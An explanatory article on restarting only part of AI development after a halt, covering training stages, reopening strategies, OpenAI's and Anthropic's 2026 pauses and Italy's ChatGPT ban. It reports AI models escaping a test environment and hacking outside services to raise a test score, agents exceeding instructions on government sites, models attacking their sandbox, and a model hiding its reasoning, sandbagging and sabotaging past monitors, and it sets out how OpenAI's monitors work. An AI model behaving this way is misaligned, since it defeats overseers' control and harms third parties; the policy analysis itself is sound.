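# Restarting only part of AI development after a halt

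## What does it mean to restart only part of AI development?

Artificial intelligence (AI) development is the work of training, testing and running computer systems that learn from data. A halt is a stop to some or all of that work on advanced systems. A company can halt its own projects, a government can order a halt by law, and states can agree on one by treaty. In a partial restart, whoever controls the halt lets some of the stopped work resume and keeps the rest stopped. For example, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, resumed some training in August 2026 after a two-week pause while holding back its largest planned run.

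Most writing on the subject is about how to stop. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that the mechanism for weakening or ending an AI agreement has received little attention, although it would matter a great deal to any government deciding whether to sign.

The best-known proposals for a pause exempted much of AI development from the start. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The letter specified that this was not a pause on AI development in general. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May, a single sentence that set extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and did not propose a pause. Later that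 year a group of researchers, forecasters and activists debated what a pause should be. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, records that nobody defended the simple six-month version. Participants preferred a pause just before AI becomes dangerous, a pause until a regulator existed, a total stop, or no pause. The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 70,000 people have signed the statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI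 that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, and presents the signatories as favouring controllable tools for health, energy and education.

### From pretraining to release

The effect of a halt depends on which stage of a model's development it applies to. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks, such as writing software and summarising contracts, while a narrow system works in one domain, such as finding tumours in scans. Developers now build most advanced systems as neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts those strengths, which are recorded as numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model or train it further.

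Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The developer collects a huge body of text, images or other data, and the network learns to predict it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Proposed limits usually count the computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A halt on pretraining would stop the development of new and larger models. Existing models could still improve, because recent gains have come increasingly from later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

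Reinforcement learning (RL) belongs to that later training. The model attempts tasks, a scoring process rates the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use RL to improve a model's coding and mathematics, and to reward answers that people prefer. A halt on RL would therefore stop some of the work that makes models behave well, along with the work that makes them more capable. Later training can also be cheap enough to escape notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a case in which one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek learned from the outputs of another at a reported cost of about $10,000, excluding pretraining.

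Developers alternate this training with tests, some of which check whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Testing requires inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Inference also happens when a customer asks a question and throughout RL, since the model has to attempt the tasks. A complete ban on inference would therefore stop nearly everything except pretraining. A lighter rule could forbid only agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running code. An agent is a model plus software that gives it tools, so the same model could stay available for answering questions. Testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI's pause followed an incident in which models escaped a test environment and hacked another company, as described in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini,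 2026).

Once a model has passed its tests, the company can use it internally, release it, or both. Customers don't see the internal use, which can include much of the company's programming. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. If a halt covered only releases, a company could still use an unreleased model to help build its next one.

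A company can release a model through an online service, which it can later withdraw, or by publishing the weights, which nobody can recall. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates the power to restrict training from the powers to restrict later training and inference for a related reason. If a dangerous model already exists, limits on training come too late, and authorities have to control who runs it.

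### Five ways to reopen one laboratory

Suppose a government has halted all work at one laboratory. The laboratory was selling a general-purpose model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and was halfway through training a larger one that would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Another team there was developing a model to predict the shapes of proteins for drug research, with a planned 10^23 FLOP of training. (The figures are invented.) The government could restart part of this work by limiting which kinds of system are allowed, which abilities a model may keep, who may do the work, which stages of development may resume, or how large and fast the work may be.

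If development restarts by kind of system, with only narrow systems permitted, the protein team can resume work while the two general-purpose models stay halted. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) drafted its treaty proposal along these lines, with image recognition for diagnosing cancer as its example of a system outside the ban. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of many kinds of biological molecule, as general-purpose because such models adapt readily to other tasks, such as designing small proteins. Under that definition, the protein team's work might well have to stay halted too.

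A rule about abilities restricts models by what they can do, whatever their purpose. The laboratory could resume selling its finished model once it had removed, for example, the model's knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous, and tests had confirmed the removal. For the half-trained model, it would have to filter the remaining training data and deal with any such knowledge the model had already learned. The rule would apply to the protein model too, because a system that designs useful molecules may also be able to design harmful ones.

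The government could also choose which people and institutions may resume work. It might license a few companies with good security, or reserve advanced work for a single international project. The laboratory would then need a licence to resume any of its three projects, even the protein work, however harmless, and with one it could resume all three under the licence's conditions. If it had no licence, it might hand the half-trained weights to the project that had permission.

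Reopening by stage would affect all three projects. If the government allowed inference and release but no training, the laboratory could sell its finished model again, but all other work would remain halted. The government could instead allow training first, so that the laboratory could finish the larger model and study it internally but sell nothing new. Either order would be possible under PauseAI's proposal, because an international agency would approve large training runs and deployments separately.

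A partial restart can limit the scale of training runs and how quickly that scale increases. Suppose the government caps any training run at 10^26 FLOP. The protein model could go ahead, and so could a new general-purpose model with twice the training computation of the one on sale. Training could not resume on the half-trained model, because it has already used 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the cap doubled once a year, the third increase would raise it to 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the laboratory could finish training the model. Finke calls the trigger for raising such a cap a relaxation condition, and the trigger for ending the whole agreement a termination condition. Models could still become more capable under a fixed cap, since better data and algorithms get more out of the same computation.

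Where the compute limit is set matters as much as the principle behind it. PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP would have ruled out training either general-purpose model without a guarantee of safety. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for the protein model too.

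In practice, a restart will probably combine several of these. OpenAI used both stage and scale. According to its *Path to Astra*, smaller runs went ahead under stricter controls, and the large RL run restarted on 28 August 2026.

### Why restart in part, and what could go wrong

The most obvious reason to restart some of the stopped work is the good it would do. Even people who want a long halt accept that it would sacrifice benefits. Scher and colleagues list beneficial capabilities among the things their treaty would give up, and the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for restraint but grants that delay has serious downsides. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the lost benefits far more weight. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that, for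 people alive today, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

How strongly this supports a *partial* restart depends on which systems produce the benefits. If existing models and narrow tools can supply most of them, restarting work on those would bring most of the gain at little risk. But if the cures people hope for need much stronger general-purpose models, restarting only the protein team does not answer Bostrom's objection.

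Another reason is safety research. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and that work done before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that some of the early theory had held up. Belrose's point seems right, but it supports some kinds of restart more than others. Researchers can study a finished model through inference and small training experiments. They need a bigger one only if the problem they want to study doesn't appear in existing models, and today's models are far stronger than anything available in 2023.

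A full halt also creates political opposition, because it takes a working product away from its customers and gives them all a reason to want the halt ended. Barnett and colleagues say the design of any halt must take into account political viability, reversibility and the preservation of AI's benefits. Finke makes a similar point about treaties, that a state is more likely to break an agreement if it feels too tightly bound. Allowing the less dangerous work may be necessary to keep the rest stopped.

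A staged return might also make the end of a halt less abrupt. Chips keep getting better while training is stopped, so if every limit is lifted on one day, companies can jump straight to much larger models. *Pause For Thought* calls this a compute overhang and treats it as one of the main objections to short pauses. Raising the limits in steps would spread out the jump, if governments could keep to the schedule. Belrose doubted they could, and expected that once countries outside the pause caught up, the pressure to lift every limit quickly would be hard to resist.

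That doubt is one form of the main worry about partial restarts, which is that their limits will not hold. Belrose predicted that laboratories would exploit the legal definition of a "frontier" model, for instance by building systems with fewer parameters (another word for weights) that used them more efficiently. Companies could also exploit the conditions for loosening a limit. Finke expects those with money at stake to work hard at satisfying the letter of a condition regardless of its purpose, and notes that the conditions that best track real safety tend to be the hardest to verify.

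Permitted work also preserves the means of doing forbidden work. The laboratory that may sell its finished model but not train still needs chips to serve its customers, and it still has the half-trained weights on its disks. If it has 100,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it could switch them to training and complete the remaining 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. Arms-control specialists call the time an actor would need to turn permitted resources into a forbidden result "breakout time". It would be much longer if the halt had also sealed the chips and the weights.

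In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett feared that a pause meant to be short would become permanent, while others expected limits to weaken. He pointed to the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and to various bans on genetic engineering that had begun as temporary measures.

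## What happened when AI companies halted and restarted work in 2026?

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work twice between July and October 2026, and in November Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model. Both companies acted voluntarily, and each chose what to stop and wrote its own conditions for restarting.

### OpenAI's first pause, July and August

In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The models were trying to score higher on a test of their hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training.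 He later said that AI development as a whole might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself against the new abilities.

OpenAI first paused inference for its most advanced models on the computer clusters its researchers use, but only in runs where a model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Many RL tasks involve running code, so this pause would have interrupted training as well. OpenAI also paused all RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

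OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code. It then reviewed its workloads one at a time (a workload is a single job, such as one training run or one batch of tests) to decide whether each could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes first. These decisions depended mostly on the computing environment around the model, so OpenAI could reach different decisions about two identical training runs if only one had a route to the internet.

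While OpenAI was reopening this work, it closed some more. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, concerns Astra, a model then in development. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. Critical is a level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous abilities. A model reaches that level in either of two ways:

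- it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, with no human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models one level lower, at "High". Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI based this second hold only on test results and expert judgement. It paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

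The two-week RL pause was over by 18 August, but the largest planned RL run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads were also on hold until OpenAI could move them into more secure environments. OpenAI went ahead with smaller training runs and tests, partly to gather evidence about the largest run by studying how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. According to Fortune, other research and work on customer products continued, so the halt seems to have had little effect on most of the company's business.

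Safety and alignment workloads moved into the new environments first. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend and respond to human oversight.) This order makes sense if the purpose of a halt is to give safety work more time, since that work would otherwise be delayed as long as everything else. It also requires distinguishing safety work from other work. An experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes the model more useful, and OpenAI's post gives no rule for classifying such experiments.

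Most conditions for resuming concerned containment and monitoring. Any job that ran code written by a model now needed stronger isolation from other systems. OpenAI also redesigned its network controls so that a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest RL runs, leaving some training and inference with tools unmonitored. The new rules required monitoring of all RL and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its existing models, and of all inference with tools for Astra.

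The monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. These examine what the model did, and any available reasoning, for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are supposed to pause the activity if they can't. Restarted work is therefore subject to a standing rule for stopping it again, but up to an hour could pass before anyone stops it.

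OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the inference it monitors. If a job needs 1,000 chips to run a model, the monitoring needs about 200 more, though the figure varies widely between jobs. The restarted work needs this extra computation for as long as the monitoring continues, so a company in a close race would have a reason to reduce it once the memory of the incident had faded.

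OpenAI was much less specific about the largest run. It wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding, but named no test result that would be sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework during these weeks, so an outsider could not have worked out in advance what would count as enough. *Path to Astra* dates the restart to 28 August, ten days after the post that described the run as on hold.

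### OpenAI's second pause, September

OpenAI stopped again about three weeks after the large run restarted. On Friday 25 September, it announced that it had paused training of its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It expected to have to pause again as AI developed. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that the announcement came hours after the disclosure that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

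OpenAI later said it had halted training and testing of its most capable models because an internal research model had briefly gained limited access to the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report from 23 October. The timing had made the government incidents look like the cause.

That incident much more likely happened on 20 September than on 2 September, the date Reuters gives. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days of suspension, which puts the start of the suspension at 20 September. For the Reuters date to be right, either OpenAI left the models running for more than two weeks after the incident or Radar Digital's figure is badly wrong. A dropped zero in the Reuters date is a simpler explanation. If the incident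 happened on 20 September, OpenAI stopped work within about a day and told the public five days afterwards.

The second halt showed that OpenAI had restarted work before its containment was good enough. In August the company had described controls meant to keep its riskier work off the internet, and said it had started to put them in place. Within five weeks a model had got onto the internet, either because the controls were not yet in place in that model's environment or because they failed there. In the company's defence, the access was brief and limited, and the halt came quickly. Altman said on the day of the announcement that the Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe event the company had seen. Restarting in stages is a good idea because it allows a small failure to be caught before it becomes a large one, provided that someone is willing to stop again.

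The restart on 1 October was simpler than the one in August. OpenAI resumed RL on its most advanced models and internal use of them on the same day, with a new ban on internet access during training. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and testing. The company also had its strongest models attack the boundaries of those environments, and they found further weaknesses.

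In August OpenAI held some jobs back and let others go ahead. In October it let all of its most advanced training resume but limited what the models could access while they trained. This kind of limit can last because the company can keep it without giving up any particular project. But a model that will later work online has to practise offline, and if that makes the product worse, the company will want exceptions.

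### Anthropic's delay, November to January

No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). As of early December, the work had not restarted, and nobody outside the company could judge how strictly it would apply its conditions.

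Anthropic postponed the start of the new model's training run, which is easier to manage than stopping a run in progress because there is no half-trained model to store and guard. Tightening security before pretraining also makes sense in itself, because the weights become worth stealing as the run proceeds.

Everything else could continue, including research and further training of existing models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists other voluntary steps from Amodei's essay, including pausing model launches and an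 experimental 14-day wait before new models help with research on their successors.

How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continued during it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News. At that rate, six weeks of continued research would produce about as much improvement as twelve weeks did in 2025.

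Some readers suspected that the delay set the company back even less than that. A company that has just finished pretraining one model may want its chips for RL on that model before it pretrains the next, so it could announce a delay that it was going to take anyway. Archimedes, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, raised this possibility under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) and asked whether anyone could tell such a delay from one the company would not otherwise have taken. Another commenter noticed that the six weeks would end at about the time the new US Congress took its seats. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing in Washington as the balance of power there was about to shift.

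Others on the forum replied that faking a pause would not be worth it. Jacob Young argued that after such a public statement, using the delay as cover for racing ahead would be egregious enough for someone inside to expose it. A commenter called Afterimage thought Anthropic would be throwing away its reputation for very little. RogerDearnaley pointed to other sacrifices in Amodei's essay, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving the models' abilities to safety work.

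These are good reasons to believe that the delay is real. They are weaker evidence against a milder suspicion, that the announcement is true but the delay set Anthropic back little because its chips and researchers had other useful work for those weeks. In that case nobody would have needed to lie, so a whistleblower would have nothing to expose. Anthropic could settle the matter by showing the start date it had planned for pretraining before it decided to delay, and what its chips did instead. It has begun giving outside evaluators access close to that of an employee, and they might be able to check both. Anthropic's stock rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, which suggests that the delay did not alarm investors. This is weak evidence, though, because other news could have moved the price.

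This suspicion applies less to OpenAI's two pauses, because both followed incidents whose timing the company did not choose. OpenAI also says its new security requirements brought great cost and delays to its most advanced research.

### Who decided when to restart

None of these halts tested what happens when a company wants to resume and somebody else objects. OpenAI twice decided that its own safeguards were adequate, and Anthropic will do the same in January. Outside experts at METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined OpenAI's systems and reported several vulnerabilities on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The US government showed little interest in taking over the decision. Condon reports that President Trump told reporters in the week of OpenAI's second pause that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

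The same government had restricted finished models that summer. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and then restored access. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had abilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. The government set the terms of these partial restarts, and its terms were hardly clearer than the companies' own. Fortune describes it as restricting and selectively releasing models with few rules and little transparency.

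It is unclear whether Google, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek held back any comparable work in these months. Condon notes that several other AI companies disclosed that their models had acted outside their instructions, but a company can disclose an incident without halting work. How long a company can wait depends heavily on whether its rivals also stop. If they carry on, it loses some of its lead each week and has a growing incentive to decide that its conditions for restarting are met.

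In July, employees at several of the leading companies had said in an open letter that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the companies' temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted slowdowns that were predictable and that outsiders could verify. He also thought that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI's research model reached the internet less than three weeks later.

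## Should release or training be reopened first?

When a halt covers both training new models and using finished ones, whoever controls it has to decide which to allow first. In a release-first restart, existing models go back into use while training of stronger ones stays stopped. In a training-first restart, companies may build and test new models but may not sell them or publish their weights.

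### Release first

The developer and the government know roughly what a model sold before the halt can do, because customers have complained about it, outside researchers have tested it and people have tried to misuse it. Releasing it again restores most of the everyday benefits of AI at once. If nobody trains anything stronger in the meantime, banks, hospitals and software companies can also prepare for a fixed set of abilities.

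Developers know less about their finished models than this argument assumes. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a new test in which a model could attack the security systems around it instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company had already finished, tried to do so in 56% of runs. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers, and the model had instructions to develop attacks, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. But it suggests that a developer can discover an important tendency after finishing a model.

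Stopping training does not fully stop progress either, because researchers can use released models to invent better training methods for the first large run after the halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would restrict some research for this reason, according to the institute's *Summary*. The frontier also stays fixed only if every leading developer stops. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes Anthropic's reasoning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections.

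The most obvious risk of reopening release first is misuse, since a model that helps a hospital's software team can also help a criminal. Older models may also be easier to misuse. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Sol refused 59% of them and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%. If a restart had allowed Sol's release but no further training, the public would have been left with the model that is easier to trick. But Astra is much better at hacking, so each of its failures could do more harm.

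A sensible release-first rule would probably allow small amounts of training to fix faults in models already in use. The MIRI draft would allow this, because it bans further training only above 10^23 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the computation needed to train a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model. Companies could use the same allowance to make their models more capable, so someone would have to check what they used it for.

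Sales can also fund later training. If a company sells its existing models during a two-year halt on training, it can spend the income on data centres and begin a far larger training run the day the halt ends. A government could prevent much of this by restricting chip purchases, but it would have to adopt that rule at the same time as the restart.

All of this assumes that companies release their models through online services. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its refusals and keep improving it on their own chips, so publishing weights reopens some training as well as use. A release-first restart should forbid publishing a model's weights unless the government is willing to have that model in circulation permanently.

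### Training first

The best argument for reopening training first is Belrose's, that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) supports it. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Astra had more control over this written reasoning than Sol, and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Researchers who had only Sol to study would have trusted the monitors too much.

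Training can also produce better-behaved models. Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time in the test where Astra never did, and OpenAI credits several changes to its training methods for making Astra better aligned. A clean result is weaker evidence when a model is better at concealing its reasoning, but a fall from 56% to zero is still encouraging.

If companies test strong models before selling them, other people also get time to prepare. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown security flaws. The company began reporting them to the maintainers of the affected software, who could start repairs before any customer had access to the model.

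However, a ban on sales does not prevent accidents inside the laboratory, where a model can be more dangerous than it is in customers' hands. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, and also got into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full hacking ability. After further tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards it was using for customers at the time would have prevented the incident.

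OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to continue developing a model with High abilities, but not to release it until the risks have been sufficiently reduced. At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development too, whatever the company's plans for release. It therefore puts training before release at the High level but restricts both at the Critical level. By 28 September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model.

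Theft is also a greater danger if training reopens first. Someone who steals an unreleased model gets abilities that nobody can buy, and has no obligation to keep the model off the market. The thief may also get a version that hasn't had its safety training yet. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. This helps, but the weights must still be usable on the chips that train the model.

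The longer companies build models without releasing them, the less everyone else knows about what AI can do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that products on the market generate user reports, press coverage and independent research that internal models don't. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose about an internal model. After a year of rules that allow training but not release, legislators could be debating limits for models far weaker than the ones that exist, and the eventual release would come as a shock. Companies could narrow the gap by publishing test results, and a government could make that a condition of the restart.

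### Internal use needs its own rule

A company that is allowed to train a model but not sell it will want to use it internally. Kwon and Casper list several ways in which a system in internal use can be riskier than the version customers get. Staff often use versions that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The system may read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. It may also direct other AI systems, with little human oversight of what they do together.

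Most of these powers bear on building the next model, so a ban on release alone would still allow the use that most speeds up AI development. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, describes how this could reinforce itself. AI researchers are among a company's scarcest and most expensive staff, so the company with the best model gains most from automating their work and pulls further ahead. Stix and colleagues expect that companies may therefore choose to release less, and that some systems may never leave the company. If they are right, a ban on release would restrict the leading companies less than it appears to, because they were already inclined to release less.

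A complete ban on internal use would go too far, because nobody can test a model without running it. The government would have to allow testing while forbidding ordinary work, and it could distinguish the two by what happens to the output. Having the model write a program would count as a test if staff only scored the program, but as ordinary work if they added it to the company's codebase. Safety research is harder to classify, because using one model to find faults in another is useful work, and arguably the kind a halt is meant to make time for.

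Companies already treat internal use as a separate step. OpenAI requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait also applies at the internal-use stage.

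The law is less consistent. Kwon and Casper found that under a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, enforcement would begin only when a company released a system externally. California's SB 53 addresses internal use but does not define the important word "extensively". Legislators who copied the federal bill's wording into a law imposing a halt would still allow internal use, perhaps unintentionally.

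### The debate over internal-only models

This question arose at the two leading companies in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. An intermediate proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

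Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of its models. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Anthropic's reply seems right, since keeping a model internal protects against misuse by outsiders and leaves fewer people and systems to watch. But the employees' main complaint was about control. If a model is hard to contain in tests, internal-only use still leaves it next to the company's code, chips and weights, where a failure could do the most damage. The employees who want training to stop have the more consistent position if they are right about how badly containment is going. That is hard to judge from unnamed sources, and it is unclear from a count of two dozen how widely their colleagues share the view.

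Some people hope for a compromise in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and the public gets products built with them for business, science and mathematics. This would deliver some of the benefits without giving customers the model itself. It would also leave a handful of companies with abilities that nobody else had, which is one of the two dangers Stix and colleagues worry about most. (The other is a model that secretly pursues its own goals while doing AI research.)

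### Why RL blurs the line between running and training

Both kinds of restart depend on distinguishing running a model from training it. RL makes this difficult because a developer has to run the model many times to train it. Until the weights change, the developer is doing the same thing as someone testing the model, and much the same thing as a customer using it.

When a developer trains a model on its own attempts at tasks, running the model to produce those attempts can take up a large part of the computation. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two operations for each weight in the model, and learning from that token takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, producing the attempts accounts for a quarter of the total. If the model makes eight attempts of equal length at each task and the developer trains only on the best, producing them takes 16 operations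 per weight for every 6 used for learning, or about 73% of the total.

If release were reopened first, a company could do much of the work of reinforcement learning without breaking the ban on training. It could have an existing model attempt millions of tasks, describe this as testing, and store the scored attempts until training was legal again. This would give the company a head start, although the stored attempts would become less useful as training changed the model, because a model learns best from its own recent attempts.

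The problem with reopening training first is that a model already acts during RL, writing and running programs and using tools. If its training tasks come from the company's own unfinished work, the same attempt can train the model and get the work done. A ban on internal use would then achieve little unless it also restricted what the company could do with the results. The monitoring that OpenAI requires for all of Astra's inference with tools avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to decide what the inference is for.

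### Which order have people chosen?

The proposals for a long halt mostly favour reopening release first, though only implicitly. PauseAI would require a guarantee of safety before large training runs, and would allow deployment only once a model has no dangerous capabilities. A developer has to meet the training condition before the model exists, so it cannot do so by testing the model. The deployment condition is much easier to check, because independent testers can examine a finished model against common standards, although PauseAI warns against relying on such tests alone. Existing models could therefore return fairly soon, while new training waited for a guarantee that PauseAI concedes may never come.

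MIRI's draft has a similar effect, because it limits training and research but not ordinary use of existing models. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so people could keep using models trained with over ten times the computation that the draft would allow for a new one.

Italy once halted the use of an AI system without halting training. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT after a data breach exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The order restricted the processing of Italian users' data, but OpenAI could still train models elsewhere.

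The authority then published a list of conditions for lifting the block, in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). By 30 April OpenAI had to:

- explain on its website how it used personal data, and show this to Italian users before they registered;
- ask users to declare that they were adults;
- let people correct or erase false information about themselves, and object to the use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT;
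- rely on consent or "legitimate interest", and no longer on a contract with the user, as its legal basis for training on personal data.

Other requirements had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May, submit a plan for an age-verification system by 31 May, and have that system working by 30 September.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the ban, when OpenAI had carried out most of the measures, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023). In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million. The charges listed in the court's judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) included failing to carry out the information campaign. The court annulled the fine in March 2026, but almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't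 even close* (2026), so the ruling does little to establish whether OpenAI had met the conditions for ChatGPT's return.

The Garante had the most power over OpenAI while the service was off, but the campaign was due after it came back on. A government reopening AI in part would do better to require the important measures before the restart. The case also suggests that a halt on use can influence training, but only modestly. OpenAI had to change its legal basis for training on personal data and give people a way to object, but the conditions did not require it to retrain any model.

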